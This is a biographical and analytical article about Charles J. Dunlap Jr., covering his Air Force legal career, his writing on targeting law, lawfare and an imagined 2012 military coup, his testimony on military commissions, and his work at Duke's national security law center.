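# Charles J. Dunlap Jr.: Air Force lawyer, Duke Law professor and writer on the law of war

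## Education and Air Force career, 1972 to 2010

Charles J. Dunlap Jr. is an American lawyer and retired Air Force major general who teaches at Duke Law School in North Carolina. He spent 34 years as a military lawyer and finished as Deputy Judge Advocate General, the second most senior uniformed lawyer in the Air Force. People read him mainly for his arguments about the military's place in a democracy, about "lawfare" (the use or misuse of law in place of traditional military means to achieve a military objective) and about weapons that can select and engage targets on their own.

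Much of the record of Dunlap's career comes from his employers. The fullest account is the U.S. Air Force's official biography, *Major General Charles J. Dunlap Jr*, which dates all 17 of his assignments. Duke Law's *Major General Charles J. Dunlap, Jr. USAF (Ret.)* adds some awards and a few details, and the profile on his own blog, Duke University's *About Maj. Gen. Charles J. Dunlap, Jr., USAF (Ret.)*, covers the same material. Personnel offices usually get posting dates right, but descriptions of how legal advice worked under Dunlap deserve more caution because they mostly come from him.

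Dunlap earned a bachelor's degree from St. Joseph's University in Philadelphia in 1972. In May of that year he became a second lieutenant through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a program for college students. He earned a law degree from Villanova University in 1975, joined the Pennsylvania bar the same year and began work as an Air Force lawyer in January 1976. In 1991 the Air Force sent him to the National War College in Washington for a year, and he was a distinguished graduate in 1992. That year he also published a prize-winning essay about an imagined American military coup.

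### What a judge advocate does

A judge advocate, or JAG, is a military officer who serves as a lawyer. Many Americans know the title from the television series *JAG*, whose hero is a Navy lawyer and former fighter pilot. In *It Ain't No TV Show*, published in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, Dunlap (2003) used the series to explain the real job. He wrote that a documentary about military lawyers would show them investigating medical malpractice claims, reviewing contracts worth millions of dollars, prosecuting airmen for drug use and helping young families draft their first wills.

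The role of lawyers in combat had changed in little more than a decade. Dunlap attributed this to opponents who cannot match American forces and instead try to separate the American public from its government and military. An attack that appears unlawful helps them do this, so commanders want legal advice before an attack.

Getting legal advice early enough was a practical problem. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, fifty or sixty intelligence staff, plus pilots, might work on a single fast-moving target. The lawyers in the operations center were sometimes among the last to see it, and the center cancelled some strikes because of the risk to civilians after fighters had already begun searching for the target. Dunlap thought the cancellations were probably right but wastefully late. His evidence is thin but close to the events. It comes from conversations with Captain Jennifer Maceda, a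 former intelligence officer who had worked on those targets and who also helped him with the article.

Dunlap's remedy was for lawyers to learn the work of the people they advise. He wrote that the law is often the easiest part of the job, and that a lawyer who does not know what a given bomb does or how a mission comes together will often go unheard. He also held that troops instinctively trust a lawyer in uniform more than a civilian one, but he offered no measurements to support this. He did not discuss what a lawyer should do when a commander listens carefully and then ignores the advice.

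### Base legal offices, a classroom and a bench

Dunlap started as an assistant in the legal office at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in January 1976 and moved to Osan Air Base in South Korea in April 1977. In May 1978 he moved to RAF Upper Heyford in England, where he ran the civil law division and, from December, military justice. Lawyers in such offices decide many small matters, such as whether to pay a claim or whether the evidence against an airman will support a charge. In 1979 he took a course for career prosecutors, and the Air Force's European command named him its outstanding young judge advocate.

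Dunlap began teaching at the Air Force's law school for judge advocates at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama in March 1980, and ended as head of its military justice division. One of his subjects was the law of war, the rules on how armed conflict may be fought, which was then largely confined to the classroom. In *How Can the Law Serve as the Basis for "Humanitarian Intervention"?*, a talk he gave to newspaper editors at a Crimes of War Project seminar in May 2000, he recalled that lawyers at that time were not involved in operations "looking at targets." He said this changed with the Gulf War of 1991.

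In July 1984 he became a staff judge advocate for the first time, at the 97th Bombardment Wing in Blytheville, Arkansas. A staff judge advocate is the senior lawyer advising the commander of a base, wing or larger command, so he was now responsible for all the legal advice his office gave the wing commander. From July 1987 to June 1989 he was a circuit military judge and tried cases across 22 states. A military judge decides which evidence a court-martial may hear and, if the accused chooses trial by judge alone, whether the accused is guilty. He then spent two years working on personnel law at Air Force headquarters before attending the war college.

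### Advising on a strike near homes

From 1992 onward, most of his posts were with commands that planned or fought wars. The hardest question for a lawyer in such a command is whether a commander may attack a particular target, and the answer depends on three rules. In a hypothetical case that illustrates them, a surveillance aircraft finds a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher parked beside a row of houses. A fighter is ten minutes away, the launcher could drive off at any moment, and the commander asks the lawyer in the operations center whether the fighter may strike.

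The lawyer starts with distinction, the duty to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. *Air Force Operations & the Law* (Klein, Youngner and colleagues, 2009), a handbook for military lawyers that Dunlap helped review, gives the usual definition of a military objective as an object that by its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The launcher qualifies by its nature. The houses do not qualify, though one would by its use if soldiers were firing from it. If the camera had shown only a truck under a tarpaulin, the lawyer would ask what evidence showed that it was military. Since a July 2023 update to its Law of War Manual, the Department of Defense has recognized a legal duty to presume that people and objects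 are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Earlier editions, all published after Dunlap's service, took the contrary position.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the commander expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula exists for comparing the two, so the commander has to make a judgment. Suppose a dozen people are probably asleep in the house nearest the launcher. If the launcher threatens aircraft due overhead that night, the advantage of destroying it is large. If it has broken down and carries no missiles, the same expected harm is far more likely to be excessive. The commander's judgment is assessed on the information available at the time, not on what investigators find afterwards. The residents also keep their protection even though the enemy parked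 the launcher near them. The enemy has its own duty to keep weapons away from civilians, but Defence Online (2016) reported that the Pentagon's 2016 revision of the manual made clear that even human shields generally remain civilians protected by the rule against excessive harm.

An attacker must also take precautions, which are feasible steps to spare civilians. Common ones are checking the target again, warning residents, estimating casualties and choosing a different weapon. In this case the commander would probably lose the target by giving a warning, so the lawyer asks whether the fighter carries a smaller bomb, whether the pilot could approach along the line of the road so that a miss lands in a field, and whether the strike could wait until the launcher is clear of the houses. These questions draw on the knowledge of weapons that Dunlap insisted on. Computer programs can predict blast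 damage, but there may be no time to run them, and the lawyer then has to work from what the aircraft is carrying and what surrounds the target. Dunlap wrote that commanders want options and not a bare refusal. Here the lawyer might approve the strike if the pilot uses the smaller bomb and approaches from the north.

The lawyer can normally assume that the bomb itself is legal, because headquarters lawyers conduct a weapons review before a weapon is fielded. They check whether a treaty bans it, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and whether it causes more suffering than its military purpose requires, compared with similar weapons already in use. Commanders may then assume, as Klein and colleagues explain, that the weapons issued to them are lawful for their intended purposes. An instruction that the U.S. Air Force (2011) issued the year after Dunlap retired made the Judge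 Advocate General responsible for reviewing every weapon the service develops, buys or modifies, except those in highly secret "special access" programs. The U.S. Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018) assigns those to civilian lawyers in the General Counsel's office. The 2018 instruction also calls for review at the earliest possible stage, including research, and requires a new review when someone proposes a use that earlier reviewers did not reasonably contemplate. The lawyer must still consider the houses, because a lawful bomb can be dropped unlawfully.

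### Senior lawyer to the combat commands

Dunlap first faced these questions from July 1992 to January 1995 as deputy staff judge advocate of U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. He became a colonel there in 1993 and also served in Somalia. From January 1995 to July 1998 he was staff judge advocate of U.S. Strategic Command in Nebraska, the headquarters for nuclear war planning, where the rules were much harder to apply.

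He described that work in *Taming Shiva*, a 1997 article in the *Air Force Law Review*. A former head of the command, General George Lee Butler, had called nuclear weapons "morally indefensible," and Dunlap replied that planners could and did apply the law of war to them. They could lower a weapon's explosive yield, use several small weapons instead of one large one, change the height of the burst or move the aim point away from a city. A planning system estimated the dead and injured for each strike. Dunlap warned lawyers not to let its figures replace their own judgment. The warning was justified because the system counted only casualties from effects within six months, which left out cancers that appear years later.

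The article also describes how lawyers became involved in nuclear planning. After a classified study by Dunlap's staff in 1995, they joined the planners' meetings, and during the command's big exercise of November 1996 a legal team was on duty around the clock. By then 96 percent of the command's personnel had received training in the law of war. This is Dunlap's own account of the office he ran, and it shows that lawyers took part but not that they ever changed a plan. His legal argument is weakest on the scale of civilian deaths. He conceded that some strikes would probably kill many civilians, but put the main blame on a defender who had failed to move them away from military targets, so long as the attacker kept trying to limit the deaths. That reasoning is plausible for a launcher beside a house, but much harder to accept for a weapon whose fallout reaches people whom no government could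 have moved in time. The Nautilus Institute, a research group that published the article with nine other Strategic Command documents, treats the set as the command's own coherent view of the subject, which seems the right way to read it.

From July 1998 to July 2000, Dunlap worked at 9th Air Force in South Carolina, which supplied Central Command's air forces. Those forces were then patrolling a no-fly zone over Iraq. He told the editors in 2000 that he had eight lawyers in the Middle East, one of them in the command center whenever aircraft were operating. Each week he joined video conferences at which lawyers from several headquarters reviewed possible conventional targets in Iraq. He almost never saw one that would have been illegal to strike, and he thought commanders wanted the review more because they feared losing public support than because they were devoted to the law.

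In the same talk, Dunlap questioned some of the existing rules. He said lawyers had discussed whether the law allowed a cyberattack on the bank account of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, though he did not know whether anyone had planned one. The law would let an attacker kill an enemy leader who was acting as commander in chief, but it would protect the leader's money. Dunlap wanted to reconsider the immunity of civilian property because he thought destroying things was better than killing people, and he doubted the ban on blinding lasers for a similar reason. He offered these as personal views. He did not address in the talk how people depend on property to live. An army free to wreck a water system may kill many people without aiming at anyone.

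Dunlap was next the senior lawyer at Air Education and Training Command in Texas, whose main work was training people, from July 2000 to February 2002. While there he wrote his essay on lawfare and a longer article for Air Force lawyers, *The Revolution in Military Legal Affairs*. In the article, he argued that military law was undergoing a change parallel to the one microchips had brought to weapons and tactics.

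Dunlap's last post as a staff judge advocate was at Air Combat Command in Virginia, which prepares the fighter force for war. He served there from February 2002 to May 2006. He became a brigadier general in September 2002 and wrote the television article the following year, just after the invasion of Iraq. Ten American judge advocates had worked in the air operations center in Saudi Arabia during that campaign, alongside two from Australia and two from Britain. He contrasted this with Canada's practice over Kosovo, where two legal officers deployed with the force and personally reviewed every target and bombing run. He thought the United States could not put a lawyer in every tactical situation, so it kept its lawyers at higher headquarters and relied on yearly training to teach the crews the rules.

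### Deputy Judge Advocate General and retirement

Dunlap became Deputy Judge Advocate General in May 2006 and was promoted to major general. The deputy helps the Judge Advocate General supervise the service's lawyers and advises commanders at all levels and the Air Staff, the headquarters staff in Washington. According to his official biography, the workforce he helped oversee included about 2,200 uniformed lawyers, 350 civilian lawyers, 1,400 enlisted paralegals and 500 other civilian staff. Those figures are best treated as rough, because the Air Force uses the same ones in its biography of a much later deputy, Rebecca Vernon. Dunlap also testified to Congress in 2006 on trials of terrorism suspects by military commission.

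His decorations include the Distinguished Service Medal (which Military Times links to his years as deputy), two Defense Superior Service Medals and three awards of the Legion of Merit. The Judge Advocates' Association named him the Air Force's outstanding career attorney in 1992. In *Gen Deptula Remarks for National Security Law Conference Duke University* (2023), David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, ranked him as one of the finest military lawyers he had served with, if not the finest. Deptula was a guest at Dunlap's own university, so praise was likely, but he was also speaking as someone who had used Dunlap's legal advice.

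Dunlap left the deputy's post in March 2010, according to Duke Law. His Air Force biography, last updated that May, still lists him as deputy, but it was evidently out of date. His successor took over in April, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Major General Steven J. Lepper*, which fits a March departure. Dunlap's superior, Judge Advocate General Jack Rives, retired on March 1, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General Jack L. Rives*, so the service changed both of its top lawyers within weeks. Dunlap retired on June 1, 2010. Duke gives the length of his career as 34 years, counting from January 1976, when he started legal work, rather than from his commission in 1972, which would make it 38.

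## Positions he took in uniform: coups, lawfare and military trials

### The imagined coup of 2012

Dunlap wrote his best-known early essay, *The Origins of the American Military Coup of 2012* (1992), as a student at the National War College. It is a fictional letter from a retired officer, known only as Prisoner 222305759, who is awaiting execution for opposing a military takeover of the United States. He explains to an old War College classmate how the coup happened. After the president died, General Thomas E. T. Brutus, commander of a single unified force, persuaded the vice president not to take the oath. Voters later approved Brutus's rule in a referendum. Dunlap added a note calling the story a literary device and "emphatically not a prediction," but much of the evidence in the letter is real, and the endnotes cite press reports, polls and laws from 1992 and earlier.

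Dunlap reasoned that people who trust soldiers and despair of politicians will ask the soldiers to fix things. In February 1991, around the end of the Gulf War, a survey found that 85 percent of Americans had confidence in the military, far more than in any other institution. Turnout in presidential elections had fallen from 61.9 percent in 1964 to 50.1 percent in 1988. Congress had already begun turning to the military for help. A 1981 law pushed reluctant commanders into helping the police against drug smugglers, and by 1991 the Pentagon was spending $1.2 billion on that work. In the story, politicians go on to give the military street patrols, hospital care for the uninsured, schoolteaching, environmental cleanup and bridge repair, usually by declaring each problem a threat to national security.

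Officers who run so much of the government then want a say in policy, and they lose patience with the delays of democracy. Congress puts one officer in command of all the services in 2005. By 2007 it has merged them, ending a rivalry that had given each service a reason to expose the others' schemes. The officer corps also becomes more uniform in outlook, because the military takes fewer officers from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps at civilian colleges and military families live on self-contained bases that they rarely need to leave. The extra duties also reduce training, so when Iran invades the Gulf states in 2010, its troops slaughter the Americans sent to stop them. The prisoner advises the class of 1992 to refuse non-military work, give up the money that comes with it, keep the services separate and recruit from every part of society.

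The essay was co-winner of a strategy essay contest run by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. The choice was odd because one of Dunlap's warnings was about the growing power of the chairman's own office. Patrick Cockburn obtained a copy and, in a British newspaper article titled *The American Military Coup of 2012* (Cockburn, 1993), read it mainly as an attack on using American forces for policing and small wars. By the summer of 1994 Dunlap was working off duty as technical adviser on *The Enemy Within*, an HBO film about a coup plot (Los Angeles Times, 1994). *Parameters*, the Army War College journal that first published the essay, reprinted it in its fortieth-anniversary issue.

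Robert Farley, a political scientist, urged people to read the essay, but in *Civ-Milling About* (2010) he thought that Dunlap was wrong about the merger of the services and had not quite understood the military's symbolic role in American life. A more serious weakness is that Dunlap documented the new missions thoroughly but gave little evidence that such missions make officers want power. The foreign examples in his text, Canada's army before the Second World War and Israel's in the West Bank and Gaza, both concern the ability to fight. Dunlap noted that the story was not a prediction, so the absence of a coup in 2012 does not count against it. But he plainly meant the causal argument seriously, so the lack of evidence for it is still a problem.

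Several of the trends he extrapolated reversed. The services never merged, and Congress added another, the Space Force, in 2019. About two-thirds of eligible voters took part in the 2020 presidential election. Reserve officer training returned to Harvard and Columbia after Congress repealed the ban on openly gay service members. The failed prediction that matters most to his argument was about combat. American forces spent much of the 1990s on relief and peacekeeping in Somalia, Haiti and the Balkans, yet they defeated Iraq's army within weeks in 2003. Their worst trouble came afterwards, when they had to police and rebuild the country, which was similar to the work the prisoner wanted them to avoid.

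He was more accurate about the use of troops at home. The prisoner had cited National Guard patrols in high-crime parts of Washington as an early sign of what was coming. In the summer of 2025 President Donald Trump sent Guard troops to Washington, citing crime, and sent Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. But an elected president gave those orders, and state and city officials challenged them in court. In Dunlap's story the danger comes from ambitious officers and a grateful Congress, and he gave much less thought to a president who wants soldiers on the streets for reasons of his own.

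### Lawfare

By 2001 Dunlap had become interested in a different weakness of democracies at war. Eleven weeks after the September 11 attacks, he presented *Law and Military Interventions* (Dunlap, 2001) at a conference held by Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. In the paper, he described lawfare as "the use of law as a weapon of war." In an endnote, he traced the word to a 1975 essay by two writers in Australia, John Carlson and Neville Yeomans, who wrote that lawfare replaces warfare with a duel of words.

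The longer definition of lawfare now associated with him, which covers the misuse of law as well as its use, came later. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, links it to the 2001 paper in its profile of him, but Dunlap credits it to *Lawfare Today*, a 2007 article in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, though he dates it to 2008. The later definition adds a test, which is whether a legal step does a job that would otherwise need force, and includes the word "misuse" to distinguish steps that are abuses from those that are not.

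In the 2001 paper, Dunlap argued that a weaker enemy can turn the American public against a war by making American attacks look unlawful, a point he repeated in his 2003 television article. He thought this had become easier because news organizations could show voters pictures of dead civilians almost at once. His main example was the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which American forces bombed in 1991 because they believed it was a command post. Families of senior Iraqi officials were sheltering inside. After pictures of their bodies spread around the world, coalition leaders put central Baghdad almost entirely off limits to bombing, although Dunlap thought the attack had been lawful. He feared that later enemies would learn to arrange such scenes on purpose, and he cited a press report that the Taliban had parked a tank and two anti-aircraft guns outside an aid agency's office. He also partly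 blamed his own service, which he thought had oversold the precision of its weapons.

Al Firdos is good evidence that pictures can change a war, but weaker evidence that law can. Iraq took nobody to court, and Dunlap did not suggest that it had staged the deaths. The pictures would have horrified even people who had never heard of the law of war. A case from Colombia fits the definition better. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Dunlap cited, rebels there used threats and bribes to get peasants to bring anonymous false charges against the army's most capable commanders. Officers who had to defend themselves in court were not available to fight the rebels.

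The United States has used law in the same way. In 2001 a commercial satellite was taking detailed pictures of Afghanistan that al-Qaeda or the Taliban could have bought. The Pentagon signed a contract for exclusive rights to the images rather than look for a technical way to block access to them. Dunlap later gave the sanctions on Iraq as another example. They cut off spare parts so effectively that fewer than a third of Iraq's military aircraft could fly when the invasion began in 2003.

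### The complaint from lawyers

Critics objected that the word smears people who go to court for good reasons. Suppose a lawyer asks a judge to decide whether the government is holding the right man at Guantánamo Bay. Calling the petition lawfare puts it in the same category as a roadside bomb and makes the lawyer look like an accomplice. The Pentagon's 2005 *National Defense Strategy* had encouraged that reading by listing judicial processes next to terrorism in a sentence about the "strategy of the weak" used by America's opponents. A 2010 post on Lawfare, a national security website named after the word, reported one lawyer's view that that sentence had helped give the term its bad name. In a law journal symposium the same year, Leila Nadya Sadat and Jing Geng called the term "a contentious and ideologically charged concept" in their paper *On Legal Subterfuge and the So-Called "Lawfare"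 Debate*.

Dunlap answered in the same symposium, a few months after he retired, and accepted the complaint. In *Does Lawfare Need an Apologia?*, he wrote that treating everyone who brings a security case as a friend of terrorists was "wholly unfair" to the great majority of them, and he credited Scott Horton, a lawyer who wrote for *Harper's*, with warning about it repeatedly. He also argued that lawsuits make a country safer, because an adversarial hearing strips out irrelevant matters and forces the government to think its policy through. He defended the word "lawfare" itself on practical grounds. Soldiers tend to regard law as a matter of pious hopes, and he wanted a "bumper sticker" that would persuade commanders to plan for it.

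The concession is generous, but two things in his own writing weaken it. Dunlap said in 2010 that he had always meant the term to be ideologically neutral. In 2001, however, he had warned that fighters were "hijacking" the rule of law and that nobody should let "lawfare practitioners" take it over. The 2001 paper mentioned American uses of law only in a parenthesis and an endnote, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that lawfare was something the enemy did. The 2010 essay also treated a report on drone strikes by Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, as part of the lawfare problem. Alston wanted governments to disclose more about whom they target and why, and Dunlap presumed that he had no wish to help America's enemies. If the label can apply to a UN investigator acting in good faith, lawyers have some reason to worry about it.

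He also extended the term to restraint that an army chooses for itself. NATO had announced that it would not strike in Afghanistan if even one civilian death was likely, and General Stanley McChrystal tightened the rules on airstrikes again in June 2009. Dunlap called this "self-inflicted lawfare" because the Taliban would know they were safe among civilians. He pointed out that airstrikes caused only about 6 percent of civilian deaths in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that Afghan civilian deaths rose to record levels after the new rules. The incentive he described is real, but the figures do not show that the rules caused the rise, because thousands more American troops were arriving and the fighting was spreading in the same months. By his own count, insurgents caused 76 percent of the civilian deaths.

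Dunlap (2017), in *Lawfare 101*, restated the idea for Army officers. He again called lawfare a neutral weapon, used for good or evil depending on who holds it, but he put American examples ahead of enemy ones. They included private lawsuits that try to cut terrorists off from banks and social media, so he seems to approve of at least some litigants here. He did not return directly to the complaint about lawyers. His main advice to commanders was to deny the enemy material by obeying the law. His example was the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which the American commander there had called "clearly a defeat." This is the most persuasive version of the argument, because it depends on soldiers behaving better and does not require anyone to guess at a lawyer's motives.

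Military lawyers still use "lawfare" roughly as Dunlap does, and *Playing the MIDFIELD*, in the Air Force's legal journal, The JAG Reporter, credits him with popularizing the word. Most Americans now hear it in another sense. Throughout 2025, Trump and his supporters used it for the criminal cases against him. Those cases had no connection with armed conflict and did not substitute for a military operation, so they fall outside every definition Dunlap has given. The popular meaning is close to what Horton feared, because a speaker can use the word to dismiss a case without discussing its merits.

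### Trying detainees before military commissions

On November 13, 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the use of military commissions, courts of officers that try enemy fighters for war crimes, for foreign terrorism suspects. Dunlap defended the order in his Carr Center paper two weeks later. In the same paper he opposed letting the International Criminal Court, a permanent war crimes court that was still being established, try American troops, because it would give them fewer rights than an American court-martial. The same objection could be made to the new commissions, which would also give defendants fewer rights than a court-martial.

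Dunlap saw no inconsistency. He argued that the rights of American troops were a domestic question about what a democracy owes the people who defend it. Foreign suspects were entitled to international standards, which he believed the commissions would meet or exceed. The distinction is coherent, but it depends entirely on his being right about the commissions. On June 29, 2006, the Supreme Court held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the commissions as the Pentagon had set them up violated both American military law and the Geneva Conventions. Dunlap had written before the Pentagon issued its detailed rules, so the Court was not ruling on quite the system he had defended, but he had been premature in describing the plan as "fully consonant with international law."

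The ruling left Congress to decide what kind of trial detainees should have. At a hearing in July, Duncan Hunter, the California Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, rejected the option of ordinary courts-martial. He said they could force the release of dangerous men and put them back on the battlefield, The Washington Times (2006) reported. He also expected problems with evidence, according to JURIST's *Republicans press for military commissions at House hearing* (2006). Presumably he meant that soldiers who capture a fighter do not read him his rights or keep careful records of who has handled his rifle. In August Attorney General Alberto Gonzales proposed a middle course, in which Congress would write a new code for commissions, modeled on court-martial procedure but adapted for terrorism cases. beSpacific's *Armed Services Commitee Hearing Concerning Legislation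 in Response to Hamdan* (2006) quotes his proposal.

The dispute was over the adaptations. The draft that the White House sent to Congress in early September would have let judges admit secondhand testimony and some statements obtained by coercion. In some circumstances, judges could also have withheld classified evidence from the accused while the officers deciding the case relied on it. The government reasoned that a defendant who learned how it had gathered the evidence might pass this on. But a defendant could not challenge a mistake in a document he had never seen.

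Dunlap testified on the plan on September 7, four months after becoming Deputy Judge Advocate General. The hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Standards of Military Commissions and Tribunals* (2006), lists him alongside the top lawyers of the Army and Navy and Steven Bradbury, who spoke for the Justice Department. A committee press release (2006) reported that the six witnesses "largely agreed" with Hunter that the law should allow fair and effective prosecutions without hampering troops in the field. That principle is very general, and a summary by the chairman's own staff is poor evidence of what any one witness thought about the disputed clauses. There was open disagreement about secret evidence. Brigadier General James Walker, the senior Marine Corps lawyer, told the committee that he knew of no civilized legal system that would convict a man on evidence he could not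 see. Dunlap's support for commissions in 2001 does not settle his position on secret evidence, because a person can favor a separate court and still want the accused to see the evidence.

Hunter introduced his bill, *H. R. 6054* (2006), in the House five days after the hearing, and a revised version on September 25. Congress passed the Military Commissions Act at the end of that month, and Bush signed it in October. The objectors won on secret evidence, because the act let the accused examine and respond to all the evidence admitted against him, although the government could substitute summaries for classified documents. The administration got more of what it wanted on interrogation. The act banned statements obtained by torture, but a judge could still admit those obtained through lesser coercion before December 30, 2005, if they seemed reliable and their use served the interests of justice.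 The act also barred foreign detainees from asking federal courts to review their imprisonment, but the Supreme Court struck that part down in 2008.

By then some commentators were calling the detainees' court cases a form of lawfare. Dunlap was less worried. In his 2010 essay he responded to a *Wall Street Journal* editorial that warned the country could lose the war on terror in court and complained of delay in the commission trial of Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, whom the paper called the mastermind of the attack on the USS *Cole*. Dunlap wrote that American judges, and the Supreme Court in particular, had generally left civilian and military leaders the discretion they needed. He was much less confident about international courts.

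## Duke Law School, the Center and the Lawfire blog

Dunlap joined the Duke law faculty in July 2010, a month after leaving the Air Force, as a visiting professor and associate director of the law school's Center on Law, Ethics and National Security (LENS). Duke University's *Charles J. Dunlap, Jr* lists two one-year visiting appointments, then a lasting one from 2012 as professor of the practice of law. Universities give that title to people they hire for professional experience more than for academic research, usually on renewable contracts without tenure.

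He probably took over the Center in July 2011. A biography of his predecessor, *Professor Scott Silliman, Duke Law School*, dates the end of Silliman's term as executive director to that month. Justia's directory entry, *Charles J. Dunlap Jr*, lists Dunlap in the job while he was still a visiting professor, so before 2012. He still holds both posts, and Duke Law's *LENS Events* lists a talk on law and technology in war at Carnegie Mellon University in September 2026.

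Dunlap teaches and writes on the law of war, the rules on when states may use force, military justice, cyberwar and the ethics of practicing national security law. He also gives guest lectures in other courses, including one called "Space Law / Law of Mars." In November 2024 and November 2025 he showed the film *Eye in the Sky* to an invited audience. In it, officers, ministers and lawyers argue over a drone strike on a house of suicide bombers while a girl sells bread outside. The film raises much the same problem as a missile launcher parked beside a row of houses, where attacking a military target could kill civilians. Some of Dunlap's students have also become military lawyers, including two to whom he presented judge advocate badges in April 2015, when they finished the Air Force's course for new lawyers.

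His civilian honors include a 2018 award from the law alumni of St. Joseph's University, his old college. In 2022 the International Society for Military Ethics gave him its Wakin Founders Award for lifetime achievement, according to Duke Law.

### The Center

Duke's own pages leave it unclear who founded the Center. Duke Law's *Staff* credits Silliman with establishing it in 1993. Silliman (2020), in *A Tribute to Judge Robinson O. Everett*, credits Everett, a Duke professor who had been an Air Force lawyer during the Korean War and chief judge of the Court of Military Appeals, the civilian court above courts-martial. By this account, Everett wanted a second national security law center because the University of Virginia had the only one in the country. He recruited Silliman, founded the Center in September 1993 and put his own money into it. Silliman was speaking at a tribute with Everett's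 sons in the room, so he was probably being somewhat generous. But his details are specific, and he was declining credit that his employer gives him. The fairest reading is that Everett founded the Center and Silliman built it up over 18 years.

Dunlap therefore took over an established center that Air Force lawyers had built. Silliman had been the senior lawyer at Air Combat Command, a post Dunlap later held. Steven Lepper, who succeeded Dunlap as deputy judge advocate general, had been Everett's student at Duke.

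The Center's main event is a two-day conference, held every spring since 1995. Silliman said its purpose was to "inform the debate" without promoting one view, and he and Everett tried to keep it free of charge. Dunlap now charges a small fee. Duke Law's *Law, Ethics and National Security Conference* lists earlier titles drawn from the news, including the International Criminal Court in 1999, "Confronting Iraq" in 2003 and "Law in the Age of 'Forever War'" in 2015. Since 2019 the conferences have been numbered and have had no theme, which leaves room for more subjects. In 2020 the editor of the Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, opened the program by explaining when a cyberattack violates another country's sovereignty. A panel then discussed drones inside the United States, military relief work and the International Criminal Court, according to Duke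 Law Magazine's *25th LENS conference continues focus on national security and military law* (2020).

The 31st conference met on February 27 and 28, 2026, and covered nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and lawyers' ethics. War with Iran broke out on the Friday evening. The first speaker on Saturday morning was General Charles Q. Brown Jr., whom President Trump had removed as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a year earlier. The previous July, Duke Today's *Retired Gen. Charles Q. Brown Jr. to be Executive-in-Residence at Duke* (2025) had announced his two-year appointment at the university. Few law students hear a former chairman discuss a war on its first day. Samantha Kiernan, a Yale law student, wrote afterwards that law school had given her very few chances to speak frankly with officers and military lawyers. Dunlap published her comments in Lawfire's *LENS' 31st Annual National Security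 Law Conference*.

Kiernan attended as a LENS Scholar, under a program Dunlap started in 2018. He asks selected professors around the country to choose their best students with an interest in national security, and donors help pay for them to attend. The 2026 group came from 27 schools. According to Lawfire's *Conference update…and meet the Scholars and Ambassadors for LENS 2026!*, a careers panel the day before the conference had speakers from a prediction market, a cable company, a large law firm and the North Carolina state government. The Center also pays for Duke students to attend the American Bar Association's yearly review of the field. The scholars' praise is warm, but Dunlap printed it above an appeal for donations. It is good evidence that students enjoyed the weekend, but little evidence of whether the program changes anyone's career.

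### Lawfire and Lawfare

Dunlap founded Lawfire in 2015 and hosts it on Duke's website. He closes his longer posts by telling readers to gather the facts, examine the law, evaluate the arguments "and then decide for yourself!", which is his clearest statement of the blog's purpose. Silliman had a similar aim for the conference. The blog has more than 500 posts, or nearly one a week. Some are long legal arguments full of quotations from manuals, court rulings and newspapers. Others are summer reading lists, Memorial Day messages and Center news. Dunlap also publishes beginners, such as a Duke law student writing about export controls and an Air Force cadet from the University of North Carolina.

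Readers often confuse Lawfire with Lawfare, which is older and much larger. Robert Chesney, Jack Goldsmith and Benjamin Wittes started Lawfare on September 1, 2010, to cover the legal disputes of the war on terror. By 2017 it reached 10 million people a year, according to Texas Law's *Chesney's Lawfare Blog Makes Headlines, Reaches 10 Million People a Year* (2017). It now has its own institute, publishes in cooperation with the Brookings Institution and carries work by many writers, including Dunlap. Lawfire is Dunlap's own blog, with guest contributors. It mostly influences other people who write about military law, and its influence was greatest in February 2025.

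### The firing of the top military lawyers

On Friday, February 21, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was seeking nominations for new Judge Advocates General of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Dunlap responded the next day in a Lawfire post, *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?* (2025), calling the move "unprecedented in my memory" and "very disturbing." By Monday the Army and Air Force Judge Advocates General had lost their posts. The Navy's had retired a few weeks earlier, and an acting one held the post.

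Dunlap's argument begins with the Pentagon's two sets of lawyers. The general counsels are political appointees who do whatever work their civilian chief assigns, and a president who wants advice from lawyers of his own party can get it from them. Judge advocates are supposed to give independent advice, and Congress has forbidden anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with it, whether it goes to the head of a service or to a commander in the field. To show why this matters, Dunlap cited Jack Rives, later his own superior, who wrote memos against the abuse of detainees in 2003, when that position was unpopular.

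He also thought Hegseth was wrong to blame lawyers for restrictive rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. Hegseth had complained about these rules at his confirmation hearing. Dunlap pointed out that commanders and civilian leaders issue them and lawyers only advise. Most of the limits that frustrate soldiers are policy rather than law, so Hegseth could relax them himself without dismissing anyone. Dunlap had himself criticized the tight limits on airstrikes in Afghanistan years before.

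Hegseth answered the criticism without naming Dunlap. He told Fox News that he wanted lawyers who "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks to anything," and explained the next day that he meant roadblocks to a president's orders. He also described the top lawyers as a small, insulated group who choose one another. Richard Harding, the Air Force's Judge Advocate General from 2010 to 2014, disputed that in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, saying that more than 90 percent of the officers on the selection boards are not lawyers.

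David French, a columnist and former Army lawyer, made a more serious case against the lawyers in 2015, when he wrote that the rules had taken combat decisions away from experienced fighters and given them to much less experienced lawyers. But in 2025 he too opposed the firings, for essentially the same reason as Dunlap, which is that dismissing lawyers doesn't change the rules and may make the advice worse.

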